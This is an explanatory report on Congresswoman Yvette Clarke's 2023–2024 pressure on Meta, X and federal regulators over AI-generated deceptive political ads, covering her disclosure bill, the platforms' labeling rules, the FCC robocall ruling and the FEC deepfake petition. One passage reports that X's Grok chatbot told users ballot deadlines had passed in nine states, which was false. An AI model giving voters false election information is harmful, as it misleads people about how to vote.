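# Yvette Clarke's pressure on platforms and regulators over AI in the 2024 US election

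## What Clarke asked of the platforms, and why

Yvette Clarke is a Democrat who has represented a Brooklyn district in the US House of Representatives since 2007. During the 2024 election cycle she pressed social media companies and federal agencies to deal with deceptive political material made with artificial intelligence. Her best-known step was a letter she and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote on 5 October 2023 to the heads of Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and X (formerly Twitter), asking whether the companies would make political advertisers disclose AI-generated content. Five weeks before the election, Clarke led a second letter, to six companies, about a much wider range of falsehoods.

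Clarke first introduced a bill on deepfakes in 2019, before the campaign, and introduced an updated version in September 2023. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered with AI, that show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. According to the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025), she is a senior member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and co-chairs the Congressional Caribbean Caucus. She is also the daughter of Jamaican immigrants, which has some bearing on the 2024 letter. Republicans held the House majority in 2023 and 2024, so she chaired no committee then.

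### The ad and the bill

On the day in April 2023 that President Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee (RNC) responded with a 30-second video about what a second Biden term might bring. It showed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, San Francisco shut down, boarded-up shops and armored patrols in the streets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Enters Political Arena* called it the first national campaign ad composed entirely of AI-generated images. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the ad included a small line of text in the upper left corner disclosing the AI imagery.

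The ad that prompted Clarke's disclosure bill already carried a disclosure and depicted an imagined future that few people could mistake for news, but Clarke still objected. "This is going too far," she told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023). She worried that some future advertisers would not want to admit that they had used AI, according to her remarks in The Hill's *House Democrat unveils legislation requiring disclosure of AI use in political ads*, and no federal rule obliged them to. There is still no such rule today. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, found that more than 30 states had some law on the matter in June 2026 but that there was no federal regulation, and Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported in August that Congress still had not set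 a baseline.

A week after the ad, on 2 May 2023, Clarke introduced the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). It would have required a political ad to say clearly if any of its images or video footage had been made wholly or partly with generative AI. In a video with sound, the notice would have had to appear in writing for at least four seconds and be spoken for at least three. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, would have had 120 days to write the detailed rules. Online, the bill covered messages that someone had paid to place or promote, but not ordinary free posts. A cloned voice laid over genuine footage would have needed no label, because the requirement applied only to images and video. It applied regardless of intent, so an AI-made sunset behind a candidate would have needed a label just as forged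 footage of a speech would. Klobuchar introduced a Senate companion with Cory Booker and Michael Bennet, according to the Office of Sen. Amy Klobuchar in *Klobuchar Statement on Google's Announcement Requiring Disclosure on Political Ads*. Neither version reached a vote, according to NBC News in *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*.

### What a letter can compel

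While their bills were in committee, Clarke and Klobuchar sent the companies an oversight letter, which members of Congress use to ask a company or agency for information or action. Such a letter does not by itself require a reply.

The House and the Senate can compel people to provide information, and each chamber delegates this power to its committees. If someone defies a committee's subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) that members other than committee chairs may not open official investigations or issue subpoenas, though they may seek the voluntary cooperation of officials or private persons. In the Justice Department's view, a federal agency may choose whether to answer an individual member's request,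 and no court will enforce the request.

Clarke could therefore have obtained a subpoena to Meta only if a Republican committee chair had wanted one. Klobuchar was somewhat closer to having that power. She chaired the Senate Rules and Administration Committee and had presided over a hearing on AI and elections on 27 September 2023, eight days before the letter went out. But most Senate committees let the chair issue a subpoena only with the consent of the senior minority member, and she and Clarke wrote as individual legislators. Their leverage was publicity and the prospect of a law if the companies did nothing. The Congressional Research Service lists both informing the public and gaining favorable publicity for lawmakers among the purposes of oversight.

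### The six questions of October 2023

The letter went to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X, with a request for answers by 27 October, just over three weeks later. Vote Smart, which archives politicians' public statements, has the full text.

Clarke and Klobuchar first asked whether the company required political advertisers to disclose AI-generated content in their ads and, if not, whether it intended to and by what date. They could point to Google, which had announced in September that it would require disclaimers on election ads that used AI to alter people or events. In *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice*, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Klobuchar called such a rule "clearly technologically possible" and asked why Meta and X were not doing the same. Google's rule was not due to start until mid-November,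 so in early October it showed that a large platform was willing to have such a rule, but not yet that the rule worked. The two Democrats did not treat it as sufficient, writing that "more must be done".

They then asked what each company did to educate users about AI-generated content in political ads and, if it did nothing, why not. The question bears on disclosure because a label helps only people who notice it and know what it means.

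The next question was what the company had done to check the authenticity of images, video and audio in political ads, and to stop deceptive AI-generated content in them from spreading. This went further than Clarke's own bill, which had left out audio. It also touched on the weak point of any disclosure rule, its reliance on advertisers to be honest.

Clarke and Klobuchar then asked how each company detected and prevented coordinated manipulation, the organized use of AI-generated content to sway public opinion or suppress turnout. This question was not limited to ads, so it would also cover a network of fake accounts that posts for free. The move beyond paid advertising is usually easiest to see in the 2024 letter, but it began in a small way here.

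Clarke's remaining questions were whether Meta and X had worked with fact-checkers, government agencies or other organizations to identify AI-generated disinformation in political ads and limit its effects, and what tools they gave candidates, campaigns, fact-checkers and researchers to complain about a misleading AI-generated ad. For a campaign that finds a forged clip of its candidate in the last week before a vote, the complaint tools probably matter more than anything else Clarke asked about, because the advertiser has already ignored the labeling rule.

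Clarke and Klobuchar defined neither "AI-generated" nor "deceptive". Their disclosure question covered all AI-generated content in political ads, while their verification question referred to preventing deceptive content. A company could therefore meet Google's standard with a rule about altered people and events and still fall short of the literal wording of the disclosure question. Neither Meta nor X immediately responded to the AP's request for comment that Thursday.

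### The argument for disclosure

The letter and the release that the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2023) put out with it contain an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Advances in AI have made fabricated images, video, audio and text increasingly hard to recognize.
2. Voters often turn to the big platforms to learn about candidates and issues.
3. AI-generated content that nobody discloses can deceive those voters and weaken their faith in elections.
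4. The platforms should therefore make political advertisers disclose it.

The conclusion was phrased as a question in the letter, but Clarke stated it outright in an interview with the AP. She said people have a First Amendment right to post what they like, so long as they add a disclaimer that tells the public when something is fabricated.

Few people disputed that the fakes were getting better or that voters used Facebook, but the claim that undisclosed fakes mislead voters was harder to support in October 2023. Klobuchar cited an attack ad from Ron DeSantis, then a rival for the Republican nomination, with a fake picture of Donald Trump hugging the infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci, and a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren appearing to suggest restrictions on Republicans voting. These examples showed that people were making such fakes, but not that voters had believed them. Ari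 Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had made much the same objection at Klobuchar's hearing, where he said that the deepfakes seen so far had met with "immense scrutiny, even ridicule" and had hardly affected voters. Clarke and Klobuchar had no measurements to counter this. They were forecasting a "dangerous deluge" once the campaign got going. Such a forecast can be reasonable before there is evidence of harm, because a handful of fakes is easier to debunk than a large number.

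Cohn also told the senators that the First Amendment protects even false speech, and that voters should judge for themselves what is true in politics. Disclosure fits that view better than a ban does, because the ad stays up and voters learn one more fact about it. The difference mattered in practice even between Clarke and Klobuchar, who wrote the letter together. Klobuchar was also co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill with Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to ban materially deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, with exceptions for parody and satire. O'Brien reported that Klobuchar thought proposed rules would probably bar an ad like the RNC's. Clarke's bill would have let the RNC run the same ad with a bigger notice and a spoken one.

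If fabricated material is hard to recognize, platforms will have trouble recognizing it too, and a disclosure rule will mostly affect the advertisers who obey it. The RNC labeled its ad before any rule required it to. A rule based on self-reporting is least likely to reach the people Clarke had in mind when she introduced her bill, those who would rather not disclose their use of AI. The rule would still give a platform grounds to take down an ad or penalize the advertiser once somebody has exposed the fake. But exposing fakes depends on the verification and complaint systems that Clarke and Klobuchar asked about later in the letter, which is a reason to read their six questions as one package rather than mainly as a demand for labels.

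Clarke and Klobuchar had a bill, but they also asked the platforms to adopt a voluntary rule as a stopgap. Klobuchar said the companies could act "on their own while we work on the standard".

### From paid ads to everything else

There was still no federal standard in September 2024, when Clarke said in an interview, published as The Record's *Rep. Yvette Clarke on AI-fueled disinformation*, that the country had not protected itself in time for the election. She also asked for more than she had in 2023. She said platforms should put a watermark or disclaimer on any manipulated content, whether or not it was an ad, and lawmakers or regulators should require this by law. She argued that platforms are publishers and that broadcasters already had to carry such disclaimers under the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls. The comparison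 was loose, because stations had to say who paid for an ad, but no FCC rule then required them to say that AI had produced it. Also, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

On 30 September Clarke led a letter to executives of Meta, X, Microsoft, Reddit, Google and TikTok. The Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2024) released long extracts and said that "several of her colleagues" had joined her, without naming them. The signatories were concerned that disinformation had become sophisticated, that its makers targeted minority communities to suppress turnout, and that it harmed migrant communities. The extracts do not mention advertising, which was the sole focus of the 2023 letter.

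Their examples included a video, which they attributed to foreign actors, of a woman who falsely claimed that Vice President Kamala Harris had been involved in a hit-and-run. They also cited a clone of Harris's voice, which they blamed on Elon Musk, the owner of X. The voice clone clearly involved AI, but the video, as they described it, could have been made without it. Although the suppression of minority turnout was one of their three headings, the extracts contain no example of a message that told minority voters to stay home or gave them a wrong date or polling place.

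In their last example, which Clarke had been speaking about all month, the signatories wrote that Donald Trump, his running mate J.D. Vance and Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana had spread lies about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Clarke had condemned the rumors in a statement on 10 September, blaming billionaires, "extreme conservatives" and friendly media for perpetuating them (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2024). On 25 September, five days before the letter, she criticized Higgins by name over a post about a Haitian group that had filed charges against Trump and Vance (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2024).

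Its signatories said the rumors had led to the evacuation of several schools. Schools were evacuated, but the immediate cause was bomb threats against Springfield. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, disclosed that the threats were hoaxes, many of them from overseas, according to the *Election Interference Letter* (2024), a separate appeal about foreign meddling. The hoaxers, who were not the politicians who spread the rumor, may well have picked Springfield because the rumor had made it famous.

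Two other Democratic letters from the same weeks are easy to confuse with Clarke's, which differed in its attention to minority voters and migrants. Fox News reported on one in which Representative Adam Schiff of California and seven co-signers asked platforms how they were preparing for misinformation and possible incitement to violence. Earlier in September, Klobuchar and Senator Mark Warner had written to the heads of Meta, X, Google, Twitch and Discord. Klobuchar's office published their call for more spending on content moderation in *Klobuchar, Warner Urge Major Tech Companies to Address Election-Related Misinformation and Disinformation*.

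The Springfield rumor also strained the case Clarke had made a year before. Disclosure shows how a picture or recording was made. When a congressman posts a written falsehood about his neighbors under his own name, there is nothing synthetic to disclose. A platform that wants to act has to decide whether the words are true, then attach a correction, limit their reach or remove them. Cohn wanted those judgments left to voters, and Clarke had been able to avoid them in 2023 by arguing that people could post what they liked as long as they labeled what they fabricated. The extracts do not address this difficulty. They accuse the executives of "inaction and inability", then urge them to reconsider their part in combating disinformation and to explain their current policies.

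## What Google, Meta and X did after the letter

Google had set its policy a month before Clarke and Klobuchar wrote to Meta and X. Its *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required verified election advertisers, from mid-November, to prominently disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". The rule covered images, video and audio, but exempted edits that made no difference to an ad's claims, such as cropping, color correction and red-eye removal.

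Google at first required advertisers to write their own notice disclosing synthetic content and put it where viewers were likely to see it. Its *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) requires them to tick a box in their campaign settings. Google then generates the label for ads that play within videos and for some mobile formats. For all other formats, advertisers must also supply their own notice, such as "This audio was computer generated."

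### Meta's rule

On the day of the letter Meta had no rule specific to AI in political ads, only a general policy against manipulated media used for misinformation, as O'Brien reported. The company announced a disclosure rule on 8 November 2023, in *Helping People Understand When AI Or Digital Methods Are Used* (2023). It applied to ads about elections, politics or social issues anywhere in the world. An advertiser had to disclose any photorealistic image or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that someone had digitally created or altered to do one of the following:

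- depict a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- depict a realistic-looking person who does not exist or an event that did not happen, or alter footage of a real event;
- depict an event that allegedly took place, using something other than a true recording of it.

The last item covers reconstructions. An ad about a real crime would need a label if the footage of the crime was synthetic.

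Advertisers did not have to disclose resizing, cropping, color correction or sharpening unless the change mattered to the claim in the ad. Clarke's bill would have required a label on an AI-made sunset, but Meta and Google probably did not. Both companies went further than her bill on sound by requiring disclosure of a cloned voice over genuine footage. The Republican National Committee's ad and Ron DeSantis's fake picture of Trump hugging Fauci would also have needed a disclosure.

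Meta's label was much less prominent than the one Clarke wanted. According to Social Media Today, advertisers ticked a box when they set up an ad, and Meta then added the information to the ad and to its Ad Library, a public archive that keeps political ads for seven years. Users would see the label when they clicked on the ad, according to Klepper (2023) in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*, so anyone who watched the ad while scrolling and never clicked would have missed it. Clarke's bill would have put the notice in the ad itself.

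Meta would reject an ad if it found that the advertiser had failed to disclose, and it could impose unspecified penalties for repeated failures. The Associated Press gave the start date as 1 January 2024, but Meta's update of 3 January set it at 11 January.

Meta also blocked new political ads in the last week of the US campaign, as it had since 2020. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, explained in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (2023) that there might not be enough time to contest new claims so late. The block addressed one weakness of a disclosure rule, which is that an advertiser with a forged clip might accept being banned after the vote. But ads that had already run could continue, so an advertiser could start a deceptive ad the week before the block began and keep running it until someone caught it.

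In February 2024 Meta extended labeling to ordinary posts. It updated Clegg's page to say that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would label images when Meta could detect industry-standard signs of AI generation, and that users would get a way to disclose AI-generated video and audio.

### "A good start"

The day before Meta's announcement, Microsoft introduced a tool that let campaigns put a digital watermark in their ads. The watermark showed voters who had made an ad and whether it had since been altered. Unlike Meta's label, it authenticated genuine material, so it could not flag a fake made from scratch without the tool.

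Klepper reported in a longer version of the same story that Clarke said the steps by Meta and Microsoft were a good start but not sufficient. "Congress must establish safeguards," she said in an emailed statement. She objected more to Meta writing its own rule than to the details of that rule.

Three months later, she took the same view of the Munich accord, a voluntary pledge by X and other technology companies to combat the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. In a statement from her office, she welcomed it as a sign that the companies understood the danger but complained that it had "no meaningful, enforceable safeguards".

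### What X offered instead

X had no disclosure rule for AI in ads before or after the letter. In August 2023, it had announced that it would allow political ads in the United States if they contained nothing false or misleading. It promised to screen advertisers and publish the ads in a transparency center. It also said that it "shouldn't determine the truthfulness of disputed information" and should leave that to users, who could attach corrections to posts, including paid ads, through Community Notes. A ban on false ads seems hard to enforce without determining what is true.

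X described its approach more fully in a 7 June reply to Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had raised the Munich accord with its signatories. Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, wrote that the company's policy on manipulated media required two things. The media had to be significantly and deceptively altered, or shared deceptively or in a false context. It also had to be likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. X could then delete or label the post and lock or suspend the account.

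A separate civic integrity policy prohibited posts that misled people about when, where or how to vote. Fernández wrote that X was working on features to let users label their own content as AI-generated and was exploring ways to detect such content. He mentioned no requirement for advertisers, although Meta's and Google's rules had been in force for months.

Most of Fernández's letter was about Community Notes, which volunteers write. A note appears only if contributors who have disagreed in the past rate it helpful. He cited outside research in which users reposted a post 61% less often after it received a note. Contributors could also attach a note to an image so that it appeared on every post with a matching image, and about 3,500 such notes were showing on more than 331,000 posts. Notes can appear on ordinary posts, which ad rules don't cover. But they take time to appear, with a median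 of five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, and the agreement requirement may keep them off partisan posts that contributors disagree about.

### The cloned voice of Kamala Harris

Seven weeks after Fernández's letter, X's owner tested these rules. On 26 July 2024 Chris Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted a fake Harris campaign ad. It used visuals from her real launch video but replaced her narration with an AI-generated imitation that called her a "diversity hire" and said she knew nothing about running the country. His caption on X called it a parody, according to Public Citizen's *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, in which the advocacy group asked X to remove the video or label it clearly. The video itself had no such notice.

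Musk shared the video the same day with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. His post did not mention parody and drew 130 million views, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. By late Sunday he had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and made clear he regarded the video as satire.

Clarke's letter of 30 September wrongly blamed Musk for making the fake Harris ad. Her office quoted the signatories as writing that he "used AI to clone and mimic" Harris's voice, but Kohls has confirmed making the ad himself. Musk gave it a vastly larger audience and left out the caption that explained what it was, which would have been a fair and accurate complaint.

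Whether the post broke X's rules depends on how many people it was likely to fool. The audio was plainly altered, and two specialists who examined it for the Associated Press confirmed that AI had generated much of it. But X exempted memes and satire unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he said hearing the words in her voice made the video more powerful. Indicator's *Faked Up 11* agreed that most people would not be fooled and called the clip "more meme than misinformation". Rob Weissman of Public Citizen was certain that most people would take it for real, but none of the three had measured what viewers believed.

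According to B&T's *Elon Musk Violates His Own Platform Rules*, Klobuchar wrote on X on 28 July that the company would be violating its own rules if it did not label the video. Some Community Notes contributors proposed marking Musk's post as manipulated, but no note had appeared on it when ABC News published its report after the weekend. Fernández had told Warner that X would visibly label deepfakes that a credible source had debunked. Musk's post, which drew 130 million views, did not say the video was a parody. If it had, the video arguably would not have needed debunking.

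Google's and Meta's disclosure rules would not have applied to Musk's post either, even on their own platforms, because it was not a paid ad. A campaign that paid to run the same video on Facebook would have had to disclose the cloned voice, and Meta's announcement contained no exemption for parody. The wider labeling rule that Clarke wanted by September 2024 would have covered both the post and the ad.

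### The Grok correction

X did make a change that summer after officials complained about another problem. Within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race on 21 July, Grok, X's chatbot for paying subscribers, gave users false information that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Users spread the answer to other platforms, where it reached millions of people. In a letter to Musk on 5 August, published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), the top election officials of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington complained that the error had continued until 31 July. They asked X to direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state. OpenAI had already done this with ChatGPT.

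On 21 August X told Minnesota that Grok would now direct such users to Vote.gov, a federal site, according to the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). The link was slightly different from the one the officials had requested, and X had corrected the false answer before they wrote. Still, they could point to a change that largely met their specific request 16 days after they made it.

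Their request was also much easier to grant than Clarke's. Ballot deadlines are easy to verify, and a link to a government website is easy to add and uncontroversial. Grok's images of candidates were more contentious. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation*, noted that the change did not seem to address the misleading ones, including images of Harris and Trump, that people were making with Grok and posting on X in large numbers.

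### Whether the letter moved Meta

Meta announced its rule 34 days after Clarke and Klobuchar sent their letter and 12 days after their deadline for answers. GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads* noted that Meta acted a month after the two lawmakers asked why it did not require disclosure, but suggested that Google and Meta were probably trying to get ahead of regulation.

Google's example is a strong alternative explanation for Meta's rule. Both companies' rules focused on realistic people and events and exempted immaterial edits such as cropping and color correction. Meta's rule was also narrower than the disclosure the letter asked about. The two members of Congress may still have influenced Meta, since their letter cited Google's rule, but Meta would almost certainly have known what its largest advertising competitor was doing without the letter.

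Meta also had reason to expect a law. Klobuchar said in October 2023 that there was a "good chance" Congress would regulate AI in political ads before the end of the year, and a poll by Axios and Morning Consult found that 78% of Americans wanted advertisers to disclose how they had used AI. If Meta acted because it was worried about the pending bills, Clarke deserves part of the credit, since one of them was hers. But that influence would have come from her bill, and the letter might have added nothing.

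Meta announced its rule on 8 November, the same day as a House hearing on deepfakes and a Senate forum on AI and elections. These events may explain the timing, but they are less likely to explain why Meta wanted a rule at all. The rule applied worldwide, which suggests that Meta was also considering elections outside the US, with India, Mexico and the European Union due to vote in 2024.

X, the closest thing to a control case, received the same letter as Meta but adopted no disclosure rule, so the letter alone was not enough to make an unwilling company adopt one. At most, it gave a further push to a company with several other reasons to act, which is probably what happened at Meta. Neither Meta's announcement nor Clegg's account of the company's election plans later that month mentions the letter. Clarke's statement on the Munich accord listed the letter among her efforts but did not credit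 it with any result.

No reply to Clarke from Meta or X appears to be public, though either company may have answered privately. Both answered senators in writing on related matters. X's letter to Warner, who unlike Clarke had a committee's backing, is on his Senate website. The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2024), the record of his committee's hearing on 18 September 2024, includes written responses from Meta, Google and Microsoft.

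### The rules in late 2026

Meta still requires disclosure, but for less content. As of November 2026, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose realistic content that they created or edited with "third-party generative AI tools". The earlier wording covered anything "digitally created or altered". In 2024, an advertiser who spliced a candidate's words together by hand to reverse their meaning would have had to disclose it, but apparently no longer has to.

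Since 1 June 2026, Meta has used automated detection to find AI-generated material in these ads, so it no longer relies only on advertisers' honesty. The resulting label is easy to miss, because users have to open the three-dot menu on an ad and look under "About this ad" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*). Meta kept its block on new political ads for the midterms, from 27 October to 3 November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*). Google's help pages still carried its July 2024 rule in May 2026.

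X has yet to adopt a disclosure rule for AI in political ads. Its *Political Content*, in a version from July 2026, bans false or misleading election information and makes advertisers solely responsible for complying with any disclosure law, so whether a deepfake ad on X needs a label depends largely on state law. X's *California Terms of Service Report* says the company moved its manipulated-media policy into a broader one on authenticity without changing the wording. In March 2026, X introduced a rule on AI-generated videos of armed conflict and said it would find violations through metadata, other signs of AI tools and Community Notes. iHeart's *X Cracking Down On Users Who Post AI-Generated Videos Of Armed Conflict* (2026) reported that the rule does not cover political deepfakes, though the same methods could presumably find some of those.

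In February 2026 Clarke and two other senior House Democrats wrote to Musk as head of xAI, which makes Grok, about a different harm, the nonconsensual sexualized images of women and children that users had made with Grok. They asked when he had learned of the problem and what safeguards xAI had put in place, and asked for answers by 5 March, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Investigate Elon Musk's Grok for Spreading Rampant Non-Consensual, Sexualized Content* (2026).

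## Whether federal agencies could regulate AI in political ads

Clarke could only ask companies to act in her letters, but a regulator with the right powers could have ordered them to. She publicly backed the FCC three times in 2024: in February over AI-generated robocalls, in May over its proposal for AI disclosure in broadcast ads, and in August when she co-signed a letter on that proposal.

Clarke was less visible at the FEC. In July 2023, 50 members of Congress signed a letter urging the FEC to take up a petition on deepfakes (Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján, 2023). That October, Schiff, Luján and colleagues (2023) sent the FEC a joint comment with 52 signatures. Clarke's name is not on either document, although Klobuchar signed both, the second two days before she and Clarke wrote to Meta and X. Clarke may have sent the FEC a comment of her own, but she did not mention one when she endorsed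 the FCC's plans.

Neither the FCC nor the FEC had authority over all uses of AI in political ads. The FCC can regulate broadcasters and telephone calls but not websites. FEC rules require many political ads to disclose who paid for them but not whether AI produced them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) explains.

### The fake Biden call

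Shortly before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of residents, mostly registered Democrats, received an automated call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The call used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and falsely suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. State investigators traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corp., and found that another, Lingo Telecom, had transmitted them, according to Swenson (2024) in *It seems like something from the far-off future*.

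On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against junk calls. The act already restricted calls with artificial or prerecorded voices, so no new legislation was needed. The FCC could now fine callers more than $23,000 per call for using AI voices illegally and block the providers that carried the calls. Recipients could sue for up to $1,500 per call. The FCC had asked for public comment on the question in November 2023, before the New Hampshire call, though the call may have sped up the ruling.

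Clarke praised the ruling but said Congress now had to act, according to the Associated Press' *AI-generated voices in robocalls can deceive voters* (2024). She thought both parties could agree that using AI to deceive people was bad.

The ruling left AI voices legal in calls to people who had agreed to receive them. Public Citizen welcomed the ruling but warned, in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, that the 1991 act generally does not apply to non-commercial calls or nonprofits, so it would do little about election calls. The warning is more accurate for landlines than for mobile phones, where political robocalls also need consent.

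The FCC punished the New Hampshire call under a different law. In May 2024 it proposed fining Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call. Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, wrote that he had apparently intended to defraud voters with thousands of "spoofed" calls, which display a false number. That September the FCC finalized a $6 million fine for the false caller ID. It could have imposed the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

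### A disclosure rule for television and radio

As the FCC's second step, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed on 22 May 2024 to require broadcasters to ask political advertisers whether they had used AI tools to make their ads, Fortune (2024) reported. If an ad contained AI-generated content, the station would have had to say so on air and in its political file, where it keeps its advertising contracts. The proposal covered both candidate and issue ads. It would not have banned AI-generated content, and it did not cover streaming or social media.

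Clarke applauded it the same day. In a statement, she blamed "a lack of congressional action" for the shortage of defenses against deceptive AI content and presented her own bill as the way to cover online ads (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2024).

The FCC voted on 25 July to put the proposal out for comment, with three Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, according to JD Supra. On 14 August Clarke signed a letter of support led by Representatives Frank Pallone and Doris Matsui. The Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Praise FCC Work to Shine Light on AI-Generated Content* (2024) lists 12 signatories, who were Pallone and every Democrat on the Communications and Technology Subcommittee, including Clarke. Her signature therefore shows that she agreed with the letter, but not that she had any special part in it.

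The main objection was that the FCC had no authority to make such a rule. Cooksey (2024), the Republican who chaired the FEC that year, wrote to Rosenworcel that Congress had given his agency sole charge of disclaimers on political communications. He relied on a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on mail soliciting political contributions. He also argued that the 2002 campaign finance law, which Rosenworcel had cited, only required the FCC to compile certain information for the FEC.

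Three days later Weintraub (2024), the FEC's Democratic vice chair, told Rosenworcel nearly the opposite. She wrote that the 2002 law had specifically authorized the FCC to regulate certain disclaimers on certain political ads, and that no single agency could deal with every aspect of AI in elections. She wanted both agencies to make rules, which could complement each other. Pallone, Clarke and their colleagues added that the FCC had required disclosures in political advertising for 80 years. But those disclosures mostly told audiences who was behind an ad, so they are better evidence that stations could manage another notice than that Congress had authorized one about AI. The FCC never adopted the rule, so no court decided whether it had the authority to do so.

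Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against the proposal, called it "a recipe for chaos" because an ad would need a notice on television but not online, as TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content* reported. The House Democrats thought the rule would help television and radio catch up, since some of the largest online ad platforms already required disclosure and broadcasters did not. Their argument was fair for Google and Meta but not for X.

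Cooksey also objected to the timing. He wrote that a rule taking effect a few weeks before the election would confuse campaigns and make broadcasters wary of carrying political ads when voters most needed to hear from candidates. He asked Rosenworcel to wait until after 5 November. According to Communications Daily (2024), an FCC spokesperson replied that Cooksey had said the FEC would act on AI ads that same year, and asked why the FCC's changes would cause chaos and the FEC's would not. The spokesperson made a good debating point but did not address the problem for stations, which would have had to question their advertisers under a new rule in October.

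The FCC ran out of time to adopt a rule before the election. On 7 October Carr said he did not expect one by then, and the agency was still due to take reply comments until the 11th (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*).

### The petition to the FEC

Public Citizen had asked the FEC in May 2023 to declare that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, covered deceptive deepfakes. The law bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party to raise money.

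On 22 June the FEC's six commissioners split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comment, which stopped the petition. Allen Dickerson, a Republican, said the agency could police only people who pretended to represent another campaign. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democrat who then chaired the FEC, said she was also "skeptical" that it had jurisdiction but voted to seek comment, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*. Clarke had told the same outlet a month earlier that foreign adversaries could use AI to tamper with elections. The petition would have done little about that, because the first part of the ban applies only to candidates and their agents.

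Some commissioners had also complained that the petition did not name the regulation to be changed. Public Citizen named it in a second petition on 13 July. The FEC voted unanimously on 10 August to take comments and received more than 2,000.

More than a year later, on 19 September 2024, the commissioners voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking. They then voted 5–1 to close the petition and 5–1 to issue an interpretive rule, which states how an agency interprets existing law and creates no new duty. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) reports these counts. Torchinsky and Roberts are lawyers at a firm that had filed a comment questioning the petition's interpretation of the law.

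The Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) sets out the interpretive rule that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral", so a campaign that commits this kind of fraud breaks the law whether it uses AI, a forged signature or anything else. But the rule does not bind "the Commission or any members of the general public". It also did not settle whether faking a rival's words is this kind of fraud, which was the question that had prompted the petition.

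### One faked speech, two readings

Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation" Applies* (2023) argues that the law covers AI-generated ads that put false words into a rival candidate's mouth, because the candidate behind such an ad is speaking "for" the rival and hiding who the real speaker is. The petition exempts parody that does not aim to deceive, and ads that prominently disclose that the scene is fictitious and generated by AI.

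Cooksey, in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, argued that the ban covers lies about who is behind a message but not lies about what a rival said. In one of the FEC cases he cited, a Republican campaign in California sent out a letter in 2000 on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, attacking its Democratic opponent. The campaign's own name appeared in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law. In a later one, the FEC cleared a website that attacked a candidate because nothing on the site suggested that he was its source. Cooksey wrote that a campaign that openly fabricates a rival's statement is committing something closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

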